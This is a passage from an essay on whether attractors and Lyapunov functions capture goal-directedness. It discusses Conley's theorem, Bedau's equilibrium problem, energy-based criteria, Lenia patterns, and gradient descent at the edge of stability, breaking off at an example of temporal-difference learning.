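V decreases over time everywhere except on the circle, where it is zero, and at the centre, where it stays at 1/4. Gan and colleagues analyse the same system with a function that differs from V only by the constant 1/4. A system with a Lyapunov function can therefore still cycle.

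V also doesn't describe the cycling. *Landscapes of Non-gradient Dynamics Without Detailed Balance* (2010) notes that a function with this property must be constant along the limit cycle. V would fall at the same rate if the point rotated in the opposite direction. It would also fall at the same rate if the point didn't rotate at all, in which case every point on the circle would be a fixed point and the process would come to rest. V can't be used to distinguish these three processes, so on this criterion the goal could be the circle but not going round it.

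In *Limit Cycle and Conserved Dynamics*, Zhu, Yin and Ao (2004) explain how a system can move endlessly around a limit cycle and still have a Lyapunov function, which they call the potential. They split the motion into two parts. One part resembles friction and lowers the potential. The other resembles the force of a magnetic field on a moving charge and carries the state along lines of equal potential. A pure gradient system lacks the second part and cannot have limit cycles. Showing that a process lowers V is therefore weaker than showing that it descends V by the steepest route.

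Gan and colleagues raise a related puzzle about dissipation, the loss of some quantity as the system runs. On the circle, V stays constant, but the system's divergence, the rate at which a small patch of states expands or shrinks, is −2, so the patch is losing area. The patch shrinks because neighbouring paths are still approaching the circle, while V is constant because states on the circle have already reached it. The opposite can also happen. If x′ = x and y′ = −y, the divergence is zero, but y² − x², taken as V, falls everywhere except at the origin. Nearly every path in this system runs off to infinity, because y² − x² has no lowest value.

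To cover cycles, Gan and colleagues propose defining a Lyapunov function more broadly, as any function that never rises and has a lower bound. But every constant function meets both conditions for any process. *Does the smooth planar dynamical system with one arbitrary limit cycle* (2019) proves that a smooth system in the plane with one limit cycle always has a smooth Lyapunov function. Under the broader definition, such a function trivially exists, so the result is informative only because the proof constructs a particular one.

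### Conley's theorem

Charles Conley proved in the 1970s that every flow on a compact metric space has a complete Lyapunov function. This function is defined on the whole space, decreases along every path outside the chain recurrent set, and is constant on each connected piece of that set.

Chain recurrence allows the state to make small jumps. In discrete time, a chain alternates between one application of the rule and a jump of less than some distance ε. A state is chain recurrent if, however small ε is, some chain leads from that state back to itself. In continuous time, *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022) also requires each stretch between jumps to last at least some fixed time. Otherwise a rapid series of jumps could carry the state anywhere regardless of the rule.

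On the nested orbits, jumps of 0.001 can carry the point from r = 1 to r = 1.2 in 200 steps, and back in another 200. Shorter jumps can make the same trip in more steps, so every state is chain recurrent. In the system with the attracting cycle, the flow pulls the point back towards the circle after each jump. A point that starts on the circle and makes one jump of at most 0.001 per unit of time never gets more than about 0.0012 away from it. The only chain recurrent states in this system are the points on the circle and the centre.

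*Notes on Chain Recurrence and Lyapunonv Functions* (Franks, 2017) gives Conley's proof for reversible rules in discrete time. The proof starts by pairing attractors with repellers. A region is a trap if the rule carries the region and its boundary into the region's interior. The states that remain after the rule has acted on a trap infinitely often form an attractor, and the states that never enter the trap form the matching repeller. In the disc r ≤ 1 of the attracting-cycle system, the states with r above 0.5 form a trap, with the circle as its attractor and the centre as its repeller.

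Franks next builds a function for each pair that is 0 on the attractor and 1 on the repeller. He starts with the state's distance from the attractor, divided by the sum of its distances from the attractor and the repeller. In the disc, this ratio is 1 − r. In other systems, the ratio can rise for a while along a path, so he replaces it with the highest value it will take from that state onward, which can stay level along a path but cannot rise. Finally, he averages these highest values over the future, giving weight 1/2 to the present state, 1/4 to the next, 1/8 to the one after, and so on. This average falls at every step between the repeller and the attractor. In the disc, with one step per unit of time, it falls from about 0.293 at r = 0.5 to about 0.085 after one step.

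A system may have infinitely many attractors, but Franks shows that one can always put them in a numbered list. He multiplies the first attractor's function by 2/3, the second's by 2/9, the third's by 2/27 and so on, then adds the results. The sum decreases as the system moves from any state that lies between at least one attractor and its repeller.

It remains to show that all other states are chain recurrent. If a state isn't chain recurrent, then jumps of some small size never lead from it back to itself, and everything reachable from it with such jumps forms a trap. The state lies between that trap's attractor and repeller, so the sum falls there. Conversely, a state between an attractor and its repeller isn't chain recurrent, because it soon enters a trap that sufficiently small jumps cannot escape.

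Conley's own version of the theorem covers continuous time. Razvan, in *On Conley's Fundamental Theorem of Dynamical Systems*, credits Mike Hurley with extending it to noncompact spaces. Liu (2007) proves a version for random systems in *The random case of Conley's theorem*.

Franks's definition also requires the function to take different values on separate pieces of the chain recurrent set. Gradient flow on the loss with two valleys, restricted to the interval from −1 to 1, shows that these values may mean little. If the list of attractors starts with u = 1, then u = −1, then the two together, the construction gives 2/9 to u = 1 and 2/3 to u = −1. Swapping the first two entries swaps the values. The loss is zero at both minima, so the difference reflects only the order of the list, and it would be a mistake to read the function as a preference for one valley over the other.

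### Why existence alone is empty

Every flow on a compact metric space has a complete Lyapunov function, by Conley's theorem, so having one does not distinguish any of these flows from the others. The function may even be constant. It is constant on a disc of nested orbits, because chains join any two states, and on a connected space where nothing ever moves. It can be constant even if every path converges. On the circle with θ′ = 1 − cos θ, every path converges to θ = 0, but a tiny jump past that point sends the state round again.

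Franks proves a general result of this kind. If the space is connected and the rule preserves a probability measure that gives positive weight to every open region, then any complete Lyapunov function must be constant. A small region keeps its weight as the rule moves it around, and the total weight is 1, so the region must eventually overlap one of its earlier positions. Small jumps at such overlaps can return any state to where it started. Because the space is connected, small jumps can also link any state to any other, so the function must have the same value everywhere.

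The same difficulty arises in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer from a system's behaviour what reward it maximises. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) cites the classical result that a reward of zero in every situation is consistent with any behaviour. Every behaviour maximises a constant reward, just as a constant function never rises along any path. The paper concludes that only a further principle can determine which systems are meaningfully goal-directed. One common proposal, which the paper traces to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is to ask how useful it is to explain the system in terms of goals.

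### What a useful criterion must add

One remedy is to require that the function fall along at least some path. Requiring only that it vary between states would not exclude a coin that lies on a table and never moves. The coin has two possible states, heads and tails. Each is a separate piece of the chain recurrent set, so Franks's definition gives them different values, even though the function never falls along a path. This requirement excludes the coin and the nested orbits, while the attracting cycle still meets it.

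This requirement is still weak, because one can often construct a falling quantity from the path itself. The time left until a candle burns out falls by one second every second, whatever the candle is like. Massera's integral and the averages in Conley's proof are more sophisticated versions of this, since each calculates a state's value from its future. If we define V this way, the claim that the process lowers V cannot be false. The claim has content only if we can specify V without using the path. For example, a biologist might suggest that a cell regulates its acidity around a certain level, define V as the squared deviation from that level, and then test whether V falls in cells she has not yet observed. A training loss also meets this condition when engineers write it down before the run.

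This could be taken as support for the position of *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) that goal-directedness indicates only how well a formal model fits a system and so cannot be an objective measure. The objection is partly right, because whether a function was available in advance depends on the investigator, and two identical cells can't differ in goal-directedness just because somebody wrote down a formula for one of them. Independent specification is therefore better as a standard of evidence than as part of the definition. The choice of formula is still constrained, since the biologist's formula may fail on the next cell.

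A Lyapunov function can also help explain how the process responds when disturbed. Its level sets, the sets of states with equal value, can guarantee recovery from some disturbances. In the problem with two valleys, the loss at the border between them is 1/4. If a disturbance leaves u positive and the loss below 1/4, gradient flow can't carry u over the border, so u returns to 1. The guarantee doesn't cover every disturbance from which the process recovers. For example, a push to u = 1.5 raises the loss to about 0.39, but u still returns to 1. As Kellett explains, the Russian mathematician Vladimir Zubov devised a function that covers all of these disturbances. It is zero at the target and approaches 1 at the edge of the basin, so the process recovers from exactly those disturbances that leave the function's value below 1. However, its general construction again uses the future path.

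Repeated disturbances can select one Lyapunov function from the many. Zhu and colleagues show that different patterns of noise lead to different potentials, which determine how often the process visits each state. In the system with x′ = −x and y′ = −2y, suppose that independent random kicks act on x and y. If the kicks to y have twice the variance of the kicks to x, states become less frequent as x² + y² increases, so the process visits (0, 0.5) more often than (1, 0). If the kicks to y have one fiftieth of the variance of the kicks to x, states become less frequent as x² + 100y² increases, and the order of the two states reverses. Calling this order a preference of the process alone would still be unjustified, because it also depends on disturbances from the surroundings.

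Cool and colleagues leave a similar question open in their study of Lenia, suggesting that dynamical properties such as the dimension of an attractor and the geometry near the edge of its basin might suffice for a measure of goal-directedness, without the energy condition that Heylighen adds. If they are right, the measure would have to come from features that the dynamics determine, which excludes the values of an arbitrarily chosen Lyapunov function.

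### A satisfaction level with a goal

Some mathematical models identify goals with Lyapunov functions. Catsigeras (2018), in *Coalitions of pulse-interacting dynamical units*, studies networks of units that resemble neurons or flashing fireflies. Each unit has a Lyapunov function called its satisfaction level, S, and a threshold called its goal. S rises instead of falling, at a speed that stays above some positive minimum, until it reaches the goal. The unit then sends a pulse to the others, and S immediately drops to zero and starts to rise again. In the cooperative networks that Catsigeras analyses, each pulse raises the satisfaction of every other unit.

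Catsigeras proves that if such a network is large enough, all its units reach their goals at the same instant infinitely often. If every goal is 1 and every pulse adds 0.1, for example, 121 units are enough. Every unit must reach its goal at least once during any 11 successive moments at which some unit does, because 11 pulses would carry even a unit at zero past its goal. At least 11 of the 121 units must therefore reach their goals at the same moment, and their combined pulses push all the others past their goals too.

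The proof uses only the steady rise of S, the reset and the pulses, so it doesn't depend on S being satisfaction in any ordinary sense. The mass of a drop forming at a leaking tap also grows until it reaches a threshold, then starts again from near zero when the drop falls. By the same definitions, the mass would be the tap's satisfaction level and the falling of the drop its goal. These terms could be justified if S were specified independently, for example as a measured level of energy reserves that explained what the unit did when disturbed. The model includes no such specification so that its results apply as widely as possible.

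The reset creates another problem for treating S as evidence of goal pursuit. The missing satisfaction, the goal minus S, falls between resets but jumps back to its highest value at each one, so it is a Lyapunov function only between resets. In the simplest case, S is the unit's entire state and rises at constant speed. If we join the threshold to zero, the state moves around a circle at constant speed. Every state on that circle is chain recurrent, so any complete Lyapunov function for the full cycle is constant. If an outside pulse moves an isolated unit forward, the unit reaches every later goal earlier by the same amount, and its own dynamics never restore the original timing.

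## Marbles, pendulums and the charge that the criterion admits too much

A leaking tap can have a "satisfaction level" because Catsigeras's definitions don't require a process to correct disturbances. Adding that requirement excludes the tap but still admits many objects that nobody calls goal-directed, and these are the basis for the charge that the attractor criterion admits too much.

### The equilibrium problem

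A marble released anywhere on the side of a bowl ends up at the bottom, and it rolls back if someone nudges it. A pendulum swinging in air also comes to rest, even if a gust of wind disturbs it. Both show plasticity and persistence, the traditional signs of goal-directed behaviour. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, the philosopher Mark Bedau denies that either has a goal. His "equilibrium problem" is the task of finding a condition that excludes them but keeps genuine cases, such as a woodpecker hunting for grubs. The pendulum is a central case for the attractor account because Principia Cybernetica Web illustrates attractors with a pendulum coming to rest.

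Bedau also counts the endless swing of a frictionless pendulum as an equilibrium state, and he holds that equilibrium systems persistently restore such states. But a frictionless pendulum does not restore its original swing after a push. Suppose it swings 5 degrees to each side, and a push at the lowest point raises its speed by half. It then swings about 7.5 degrees to each side and never goes back to 5. If the state is defined more loosely, as swinging by any amount, the push never takes the pendulum out of that state, so there is nothing to restore.

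The frictionless pendulum counts as goal-directed only if a system may oscillate around its goal without converging on it, which Bedau says the behavioural theories allow. Gravity pulls the pendulum toward its lowest point on every swing, but without friction it always arrives too fast to stay there. An account that requires convergence therefore excludes it. Attracting cycles still raise the equilibrium problem, though. If someone catches a flag flapping in a steady wind and then lets go, it soon flaps as before, and a flag seems no more goal-directed than a marble.

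One reply to the charge is that a system has a goal only if people care where it ends up. But people can care where a marble ends up without the marble having a goal. Bedau objects that, on this view, goal-directed systems would depend on the existence of humans, although undiscovered organisms presumably have goals that interest nobody.

### Nagel's independence condition

Nagel hoped to exclude pendulums by requiring independent variables, meaning that the value of one at a given moment is compatible, within limits, with any value of the others. He didn't make clear which variables he meant, so Bedau examines five versions of this requirement, labelled S1 to S5.

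S1 requires that at least two independent variables govern the system. Bedau accepts that this excludes the simple pendulum. But S1 admits a pendulum that hangs from a rubber band whose length varies with the temperature, and one that hangs beneath a rising balloon, where gravity weakens by about 0.03 per cent per kilometre. It is hard to believe that so small a change could give a pendulum a goal. S1 may not even exclude the simple pendulum, because the pendulum's angle and speed can take any combination of values at a given moment.

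S2 requires two independent restoring forces. Bedau's example of a genuine case is the system that keeps mammalian blood at about 90 per cent water. The kidneys remove water from the blood, and the muscles release water into it. The rubber and balloon pendulums fail S2, since changes in temperature and altitude don't push the bob back. But a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet beneath it passes, because gravity and magnetism both pull the bob back.

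S3 adds that the restoring forces must be coordinated. Gravity and magnetism are not coordinated, but Bedau argues that the kidneys and muscles aren't either, since each responds only to the concentration of water in the blood. If responding to the same concentration counts as coordination, the magnetic pendulum satisfies S3 too, because both of its forces respond to the same displacement of the bob.

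S4 requires the disturbance and the restoring force to be independent of each other. Pendulums fail this condition because the bob's displacement determines the force that pulls it back. Healthy kidneys also fail it, because they adjust their output to the disturbance. Persistence depends on the response matching the disturbance in this way, so S4 excludes the systems the account is meant to capture.

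Nagel responded with the condition that Bedau labels S5, which allows a match between disturbance and response if the system's own structure produces it. His example is the Watt governor, a pair of weights on arms that spread as a steam engine speeds up, reducing the flow of steam. If the governor is disconnected, any spread of the arms is compatible with any engine speed, so the laws of nature alone don't produce the match. Bedau answers that the same is true of the marble. If the bowl is shattered, nothing pushes a displaced marble back, so the bowl's structure must have produced the match.

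Bedau also considers the philosopher Robert Van Gulick's proposal (S6) that the causal link between disturbance and response must not be simple and direct. Bedau replies by describing an increasingly elaborate pendulum. Its steel bob hangs from a rubber band in a gravity-free chamber, above an electromagnet powered by a distant waterfall, and the chamber's temperature depends on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge. Bedau holds that this pendulum still has no goal.

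But most of the added machinery doesn't lie between the disturbance and the response. When the bob moves aside, the magnet pulls it back directly, whatever the traffic on the bridge. If a camera tracked the bob and a motor moved it back, the link would be indirect, and many people would say the device aims to keep the bob in place.

Bedau concludes that systems with goals differ qualitatively from systems without them, because no added variable or causal link turns a pendulum into a goal-directed system. But adding complications one at a time is a weak test of this. No single grain of sand turns a few grains into a heap, yet a heap differs from a few grains only in quantity.

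### Goals and value

Bedau argues that the marble lacks a goal because its return to the bottom of the bowl need not benefit anything. He treats value as necessary but not sufficient for goal-directedness, and allows that someone's belief that the behaviour is valuable may replace actual value.

To support this, Bedau imagines a creature whose organ of balance contains a marble in a bowl, and people who place a marble in a bowl on a surface to measure the surface's stability. The marble moves just as before, but its behaviour now contributes to the creature's balance or to the measurement, and so belongs to a goal-directed system. He infers that a system's own dynamics don't determine whether its behaviour is goal-directed. If he is right, neither an attractor nor a Lyapunov function can be enough to make a system's behaviour goal-directed.

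The inference is weaker than it looks because the creature presumably doesn't just benefit from the marble's position but also uses it to correct its posture. Bedau replies that being part of a larger system isn't enough, since a complex solar system could contain a simple equilibrium system without either having a goal. But that solar system wouldn't use the smaller system to correct anything, so the comparison doesn't show whether value or control makes the difference.

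A better test would add a benefit without adding control. Suppose a pebble always rolls back into a hole in a bank and so keeps a pond full for the frogs. The frogs benefit, but few people would say that the pebble aims to stay in the hole. The case is compatible with Bedau's claim that value is necessary, but it doesn't support the idea that value was what the marble lacked.

*The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby, 2024) recalls an example from Rosenblueth and Wiener that counts against the claim that value is necessary. They described a weapon that pursues and kills innocent victims, contrary to its designer's intentions. The pursuit need not benefit anyone, and nobody intended or believed that it would, yet it can be as persistent as that of any other missile. Tugby also explains that theorists such as Nagel avoid appealing to a designer's intentions because they want to explain purposes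 in terms that don't already involve purposes, and an intention is itself a purpose.

A criterion based on value works better when something malfunctions. Tugby discusses a bird of prey that always wounds its prey without killing it, although its goal is to kill. A purely behavioural criterion would count wounding as the goal. Bedau objects more generally that such criteria assign the wrong goals to defective systems. The weapon's goal seems to be what its behaviour tends toward, while the bird's goal seems to be what its behaviour is for. The attractor account can claim to capture only the first sense of "goal".

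Bedau holds that something is good for a plant if it promotes the plant's own interests, which don't depend on how much anyone else values the plant. Water is good for a plant in this sense, but not for the vortex in a draining bath, even though the vortex also needs a continual flow of water to last. Bedau leaves it to a theory of value to explain the difference. If that theory explained a plant's good by the plant's natural functions, goals and value might each be defined in terms of the other. He replies that many theories of value would avoid this circularity, and that even circular definitions could be informative.

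Some recent accounts, including those of Barandiaran and Rama and *A Matter of Time*, derive the relevant norms from self-maintenance instead. Neither benefit nor self-maintenance helps much in deciding whether cycling matters in training. An engineer may benefit from a run that cycles, and a run that converges need not maintain itself.

### A supply of energy

Heylighen excludes the marble by requiring the attractor to be far from thermodynamic equilibrium. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Goal-directedness*, a 2001 revision of an entry by Heylighen and Cliff Joslyn, gives an earlier version of this idea. A stable system returns to equilibrium without any work, whereas a goal-directed one must work to maintain a state that would not otherwise be an equilibrium. On a cold day, a room stays at 20 degrees only while the heating works; otherwise it cools toward the outside temperature. A marble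 stays at the bottom of a bowl without any supply of energy.

This condition makes a clear physical distinction, but it doesn't solve Bedau's problem. The flag depends on the wind and the vortex depends on the draining water, so both meet the condition. The elaborate pendulum in the gravity-free chamber also meets it, since nothing would pull the bob back if the waterfall stopped powering the magnet.

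A stricter requirement would exclude these cases. In *A thermodynamic basis for teleological causality*, Deacon and García-Valdecasas describe self-organizing processes that would undermine themselves if left alone. When two such processes are linked, each can create conditions that both support and limit the other, so that neither runs itself down. Requiring this link as a general criterion would exclude the vortex, which has no such partner, but it would also exclude the thermostat, the standard cybernetic example of a goal-directed system.

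The energy condition is also hard to apply to computation. A computer that simulates a marble in a bowl draws power throughout. If that power counts, the simulated marble meets the condition even though a real marble doesn't. Every training run would also meet it, whether or not it converged. If the power doesn't count, it is unclear what could play the role of energy in a system that consists only of numbers and a rule for changing them.

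Cool and colleagues raise this difficulty in their study of travelling patterns in Lenia, whose rule uses a weighted average of the cells around each cell. To hide part of the grid, they left the hidden cells out of this average and rescaled the weights of the visible ones. This treated hidden cells as unknown rather than as empty cells, which have a value of zero.

They placed each of four patterns at the centre of ten environments with differently shaped hidden regions and started it in each of 360 directions. Each of the 14,400 runs lasted 2,000 steps.

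To decide when a disturbed pattern had recovered, they calculated a typical profile of cell values from 5,400 snapshots of the same pattern in undisturbed runs. They used the largest deviation of any snapshot from that profile as the limit. The disturbed pattern counted as recovered once its average deviation over five successive steps fell below the limit, and as dead if the total of its cell values dropped below 0.01.

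The four patterns responded differently to hidden regions. Orbium survived longest on average. It travelled in a straight line until a hidden region came within range of its cells, then turned away, more sharply as it got closer. Another pattern often moved along the edge of the region. A third sometimes changed into an oscillating shape and then reversed direction. The fourth, the most fragile, usually died when it met a hidden region.

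The separate tests with three-by-three hidden blocks help explain these differences. Hiding cells on one side of a pattern generally turned it toward the other side. The block positions that caused the largest turns were next to the fatal ones, from which the pattern could not recover. Fatal positions covered most of the fragile pattern's front, so it had little chance to turn before it died.

The patterns can avoid the hidden regions because they recover their form but not their heading. If a pattern also recovered its original heading, it would travel back toward the hidden region. But recovering form alone doesn't guarantee avoidance, since, as Cool and colleagues point out, a change of heading could in principle have turned the patterns toward the hidden regions. They also caution that they tested only four patterns, with one type of disturbance at one spatial scale.

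One objection to Heylighen's energy condition is that it excludes Lenia, whose patterns meet many of the classic criteria for goal-directedness, because Lenia has no explicit energy variable. Heylighen could reply that Lenia's rule keeps increasing some cell values and decreasing others, which resembles the turnover of material in an organism. But this turnover requires no energy in Lenia, so counting it as an energy supply would greatly broaden the condition. The objection is therefore strong against requiring energy of all goal-directed systems, though it leaves open whether physical systems need energy to pursue goals.

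### Accepting simple attractors

Cool and colleagues prefer to place the marble and the Lenia patterns on one continuous scale of goal-directedness. *Defining optimization*, a page from the Dovetail wiki on the theory of agents, similarly accepts that attractors represent optimizers, including very simple ones, and treats agents as the more interesting class. On this view the marble is a weak optimizer, and the equilibrium problem becomes how to measure an optimizer's strength rather than which systems to exclude.

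Bedau rejects this solution by citing Nagel's own worry that the concept would then apply to nearly all processes and so become superfluous. Conley's theorem justifies that worry for complete Lyapunov functions, but the worry is exaggerated for attractors. Frictionless pendulums and ideal satellites don't return after a disturbance, so a criterion that admits the marble still excludes them.

If the marble counts as goal-directed, then saying that a process has a goal is only a modest claim, which implies nothing about planning, benefit or agency. To distinguish the marble from the woodpecker, we would need a theory of how strongly goal-directed a process is, perhaps based on the variety of disturbances it can overcome.

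### Where the system ends

Whether a physical process converges also depends on what counts as part of it. Samengo (2017) notes in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* that goal-directed behaviour takes many possible starting states to a few final ones, so the final state carries less information about the starting state. But the basic laws of physics are reversible, so this information can't vanish. It must move outside the system or into details too small for anyone to track.

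Samengo illustrates this with Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that controls a small door between two chambers of gas. The demon lets molecules pass from right to left but not back, until all of them are in the left chamber. With 100 molecules, each of which may start in either chamber, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible initial arrangements but only one final arrangement. The demon's memory must store at least 100 bits about where the molecules started. The gas converges, but the gas and demon together do not, because different initial arrangements leave different records in the memory.

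As the marble comes to rest, friction passes its energy to the molecules of the bowl and the air, and their motion retains the information about where the marble started. If the system includes all those molecules and nothing outside affects it, it has no attractor. A damped pendulum described in this way therefore has no attractor, just like a frictionless one. *Defining optimization* raises a related puzzle about ergodic systems, whose paths eventually spread out over the state space. The laws governing physical systems are often ergodic, yet optimization seems to occur. The page suggests that optimization may be temporary. Another possibility, based on Samengo's argument, is that it is confined to part of the system.

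In mathematical models, information about where a path started can also survive in ever smaller differences. Under the rule x′ = −x, paths that start at 1 and 2 are only about 10⁻¹³ apart after 30 units of time, but one could still calculate where each began using exact arithmetic. On a computer, rounding eventually removes the difference. But if the state includes a stored copy of the starting value, the two runs never reach the same state.

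Samengo's argument also clarifies when a process needs energy. The demon can record information without using energy as long as it has blank memory left, but erasing the memory for reuse takes a minimum amount of energy. A system that pursues its goal repeatedly therefore needs a way to dispose of what it records. Each push on the marble supplies the energy that friction then dissipates as heat. But a cold draught takes energy out of a heated room, so the room needs a separate supply.

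Samengo concludes that purposeful agents don't exist in their own right and are mental constructs of observers. This goes too far if it means observers can find convergence wherever they like. Observers choose the boundary, but the dynamics determine what happens inside it. If a point moves at constant speed around one of a set of nested circles, an observer might track only its distance from the centre, only its angle or only its horizontal position, but none of these converges to a common value from different starting points.

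Choosing the boundary after seeing the result is a more serious danger. Tugby describes a cat waiting at a mousehole, whose owner would offer it salmon the moment a mouse appeared. A system made up of the cat and the mouse tends toward a capture, but one that also includes the owner tends toward the salmon. One could exclude the owner as an obstacle, but if an obstacle is anything that prevents the capture, the claim is only that the cat catches the mouse unless something stops it, which is trivial. The claim that a process converges is informative only if someone can specify the boundary, like the formula for a Lyapunov function, without relying on the outcome.

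## Training a single learner, with fixed and moving targets

Training is a fair test of the Lyapunov criterion because engineers choose the loss before the run begins. A learner with a fixed loss meets the criterion if its steps are small enough. Larger steps can make the loss rise on the way to a minimum. A learner that helps set its own target may not be descending any function.

### Fixed losses

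Under gradient flow, the loss changes at the rate −|∇L|², because the chain rule gives ∇L · θ′ and θ′ is −∇L. If the loss has a lower bound, the squared slope, added up over the whole run, can't exceed the starting loss minus that bound. The slope therefore can't stay above any fixed positive value forever.

Gradient descent takes finite steps, so it needs a limit on how quickly the slope can change. Suppose that the gradient is K-Lipschitz, meaning that between any two points it changes by at most K times the distance between them. A step of size η covers a distance of η|∇L|. If the slope stayed the same along the way, the loss would fall by η|∇L|². Changes in the slope can cancel at most Kη²|∇L|²/2 of this, so the loss falls by at least

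η(1 − Kη/2)|∇L|²

This is positive when η is below 2/K. On the bowl λx²/2, K equals λ, which gives the earlier condition that ηλ be below 2. When each step uses only a few random examples, the loss can rise by chance, so *Convergence of Large-Stepsize SGD for the Cross-entropy Loss via Stochastic Lyapunov Stability* (2026) requires only that it fall on average.

A falling loss does not always lead to a minimum. A run that starts exactly on the border between two valleys stays there, because the slope is zero. Some losses have no minimum. On the loss e^(−x), for example, gradient flow from x = 0 follows x = ln(1 + t), so the loss falls toward zero while x grows without limit. On some smooth losses, gradient flow spirals toward a circle of minima, circling ever more slowly but never settling at any of them.

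The two-valley loss, (u² − 1)²/4, has no single K because its curvature grows without limit away from the centre. Hofmann (2026) works out in *The Map Behind the Flow* what gradient descent does on this loss at each step size.

| Step size | Behaviour of the loss | Where runs end up |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.828 | Falls at every step | At a minimum |
| 0.828 to 1 | May rise along the way | At a minimum |
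| 1 to 1.236 | Ends up alternating between two values | On an attracting two-step cycle |
| 1.236 to about 1.302 | Keeps rising and falling | On cycles of 4, 8, 16 and more steps |
| About 1.302 to 2 | Keeps rising and falling | Mostly in chaotic motion, with some periodic ranges |
| Above 2 | Usually grows without limit | Almost all runs escape |

At a step size of 0.9, for example, a run that starts at u = 1.27 jumps to 0.57, and the loss rises from about 0.094 to 0.114. The next step takes u to about 0.92, and the run then converges to 1. As in the earlier example with a step size of 1.05, the loss isn't a Lyapunov function even though the process has an attractor.

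### The edge of stability

For neural networks, the relevant measure of curvature is sharpness, the curvature of the loss in its most steeply curved direction at the current parameters. On a quadratic loss, gradient descent generally diverges if the sharpness exceeds 2/η. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) measured sharpness while training networks. They computed every step from all the training examples, so noise can't explain their results.

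In one experiment, a small network learned to classify 5,000 images. When the step size η was small enough that the sharpness never reached 2/η, the sharpness rose almost throughout training. At η = 0.01, it reached the threshold of 200, and the parameters began to swing back and forth along the sharpest direction by increasing amounts. About 215 steps later, the loss spiked. On a quadratic loss the run would have diverged, but here the loss resumed its long-term decline, with many short rises, while the sharpness hovered at or just above the threshold. Cohen and colleagues call this regime the edge of stability. Smaller steps avoid it but can make training slower. In one comparison, training took 3,700 steps at a step size that avoided the edge and 1,000 at a larger one.

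At practical step sizes, the loss often falls only over longer spans. This could still satisfy the Lyapunov criterion. If there were some number of steps T such that the loss was always lower T steps later, the sum of T consecutive losses, starting with the current one, would fall at every step, because each step would replace the first loss in the sum with a lower one. The loss curves suggest this pattern, but the experiments don't establish that such a T exists.

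The loss (ab − 1)²/2, with weights a and b, shows how oscillation can move gradient descent away from regions that are too sharp. Every point where ab = 1 is a minimum, and the sharpness there is a² + b². Gradient flow keeps a² − b² constant, but each step of gradient descent with step size η multiplies it by 1 − η²(ab − 1)². As long as ab keeps oscillating around 1, moderate swings bring the weights closer in size, which lowers the sharpness of the nearby minima.

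At η = 0.5 the threshold is 4. From (2, 0.6), where the loss is 0.02, gradient flow would lead to a minimum with a sharpness of about 4.15, which is too sharp for gradient descent to settle at. Its oscillations raise the loss to about 0.031 after five steps, but they also shrink a² − b², and the run settles near (1.85, 0.54), where the sharpness is about 3.7. *Product-Stability* (2026) notes that gradient descent moves away from a minimum that is too sharp even if it starts arbitrarily close. The minima that attract the run therefore depend on the step size as well as the loss.

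### The path after averaging

Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, extend this explanation to neural networks. Suppose the parameters are displaced by a distance x from their average position along the sharpest direction, u. If S is the sharpness, the gradient there is approximately

∇L + xSu + ½x²∇S

with L and S evaluated at the average position. As x alternates in sign, the middle term averages to zero. The last term doesn't, because x² is never negative. The average position therefore moves toward lower sharpness as well as lower loss.

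Their central flow is a differential equation for this average position. When training would push the sharpness S above 2/η, the flow sets the average of x² to the value that keeps S at 2/η. This cancels the part of the motion that would raise the sharpness, so the flow moves along the boundary of the region where S is at most 2/η. If only one direction is at the threshold, the loss changes at the rate −η|∇L|² sin²φ, where φ is the angle between ∇L and ∇S. Cohen and colleagues prove that in the general case, too, the loss never rises along the central flow and never falls faster than η|∇L|².

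The central flow was tested on several networks, including an image classifier whose sharpness reached the threshold after about 2,900 steps. It stayed close to the actual run while gradient flow drifted away, and it predicted the size of the oscillations. Its derivation is heuristic, however, and covers only training on all the examples at once. The flow becomes less accurate at large step sizes and after large spikes in the loss.

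The loss is thus a Lyapunov function for the averaged path but not for the run itself. Cohen and colleagues suggest that this averaged path, the central flow, is arguably the "true" training process and the run a noisy version of it. That is debatable, since the run produces the parameters that engineers use. But the central flow also matters in practice, because engineers can average the parameters of recent steps or reduce the step size late in training, and the loss they then obtain should resemble the loss on the central flow.

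Under this analysis, the goal would also change from a low loss to a low loss within the region where the sharpness is at most 2/η. The 2021 paper supports this with an experiment in which Cohen and colleagues reduced η from 2/200 to 2/300 partway through a run. The sharpness immediately began to rise and kept rising until the run was back at the edge of stability.

Work from 2026 shows that a training run can descend steadily at one level of averaging and irregularly at another. *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (Regis and Chewi, 2026) distinguishes the fast alternation between steps, the slower growth and decay of the oscillations, and the drift of their centre. The central flow averages over the first two. Regis and Chewi's *Rod Flow* (2026) averages over only the first, because it follows the midpoint of two successive states and the distance between them. *Edge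 Flow* (2026) likewise reproduces how the sharpness overshoots the threshold and then oscillates around it, which the central flow leaves out.

*The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) offers a function that covers cycles as well as resting points. For two states w and w′, it is

A(w, w′) = L(w) + L(w′) − |w − w′|²/(2η)

The slope of A with respect to w is zero exactly when w′ is the state that gradient descent reaches from w. The slope with respect to w′ is zero exactly when a gradient descent step from w′ leads back to w. Both slopes are therefore zero only at the fixed points and two-step cycles of gradient descent. But A isn't a Lyapunov function, because in the version of rod flow that Regis and Chewi derive from it, the midpoint of the two states descends A while their separation ascends it, so A can rise or fall.

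Ignoring the oscillating part of the loss doesn't necessarily produce a Lyapunov function either. *A Minimalist Example of Edge-of-Stability and Progressive Sharpening* (2025) studies a loss with one term for an irrelevant feature of the data and one for a relevant feature. The term for the irrelevant feature causes the spikes. The term for the relevant feature accounts for most of the long-term decline, but it also rises sometimes.

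### Learning from one's own estimates

The game-playing program that corrects its score for one position using its score for the next is an example of temporal-difference (TD) learning. A TD learner keeps an estimate V(s) of the total reward to come from each situation s, where each reward is multiplied by a discount factor γ, below 1, for every step of delay. When the learner goes from s to s′ and receives a reward r, it moves V(s) toward the target r + γV(s′). Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997), in *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, explain that each update, averaged over situations, is a step of steepest descent on an error function, but that this function changes at every step.

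In general, no fixed function can take its place. Suppose that three situations follow one another in a ring and there are no rewards, so the correct values are all zero. With a suitable unit of time, the averaged updates are

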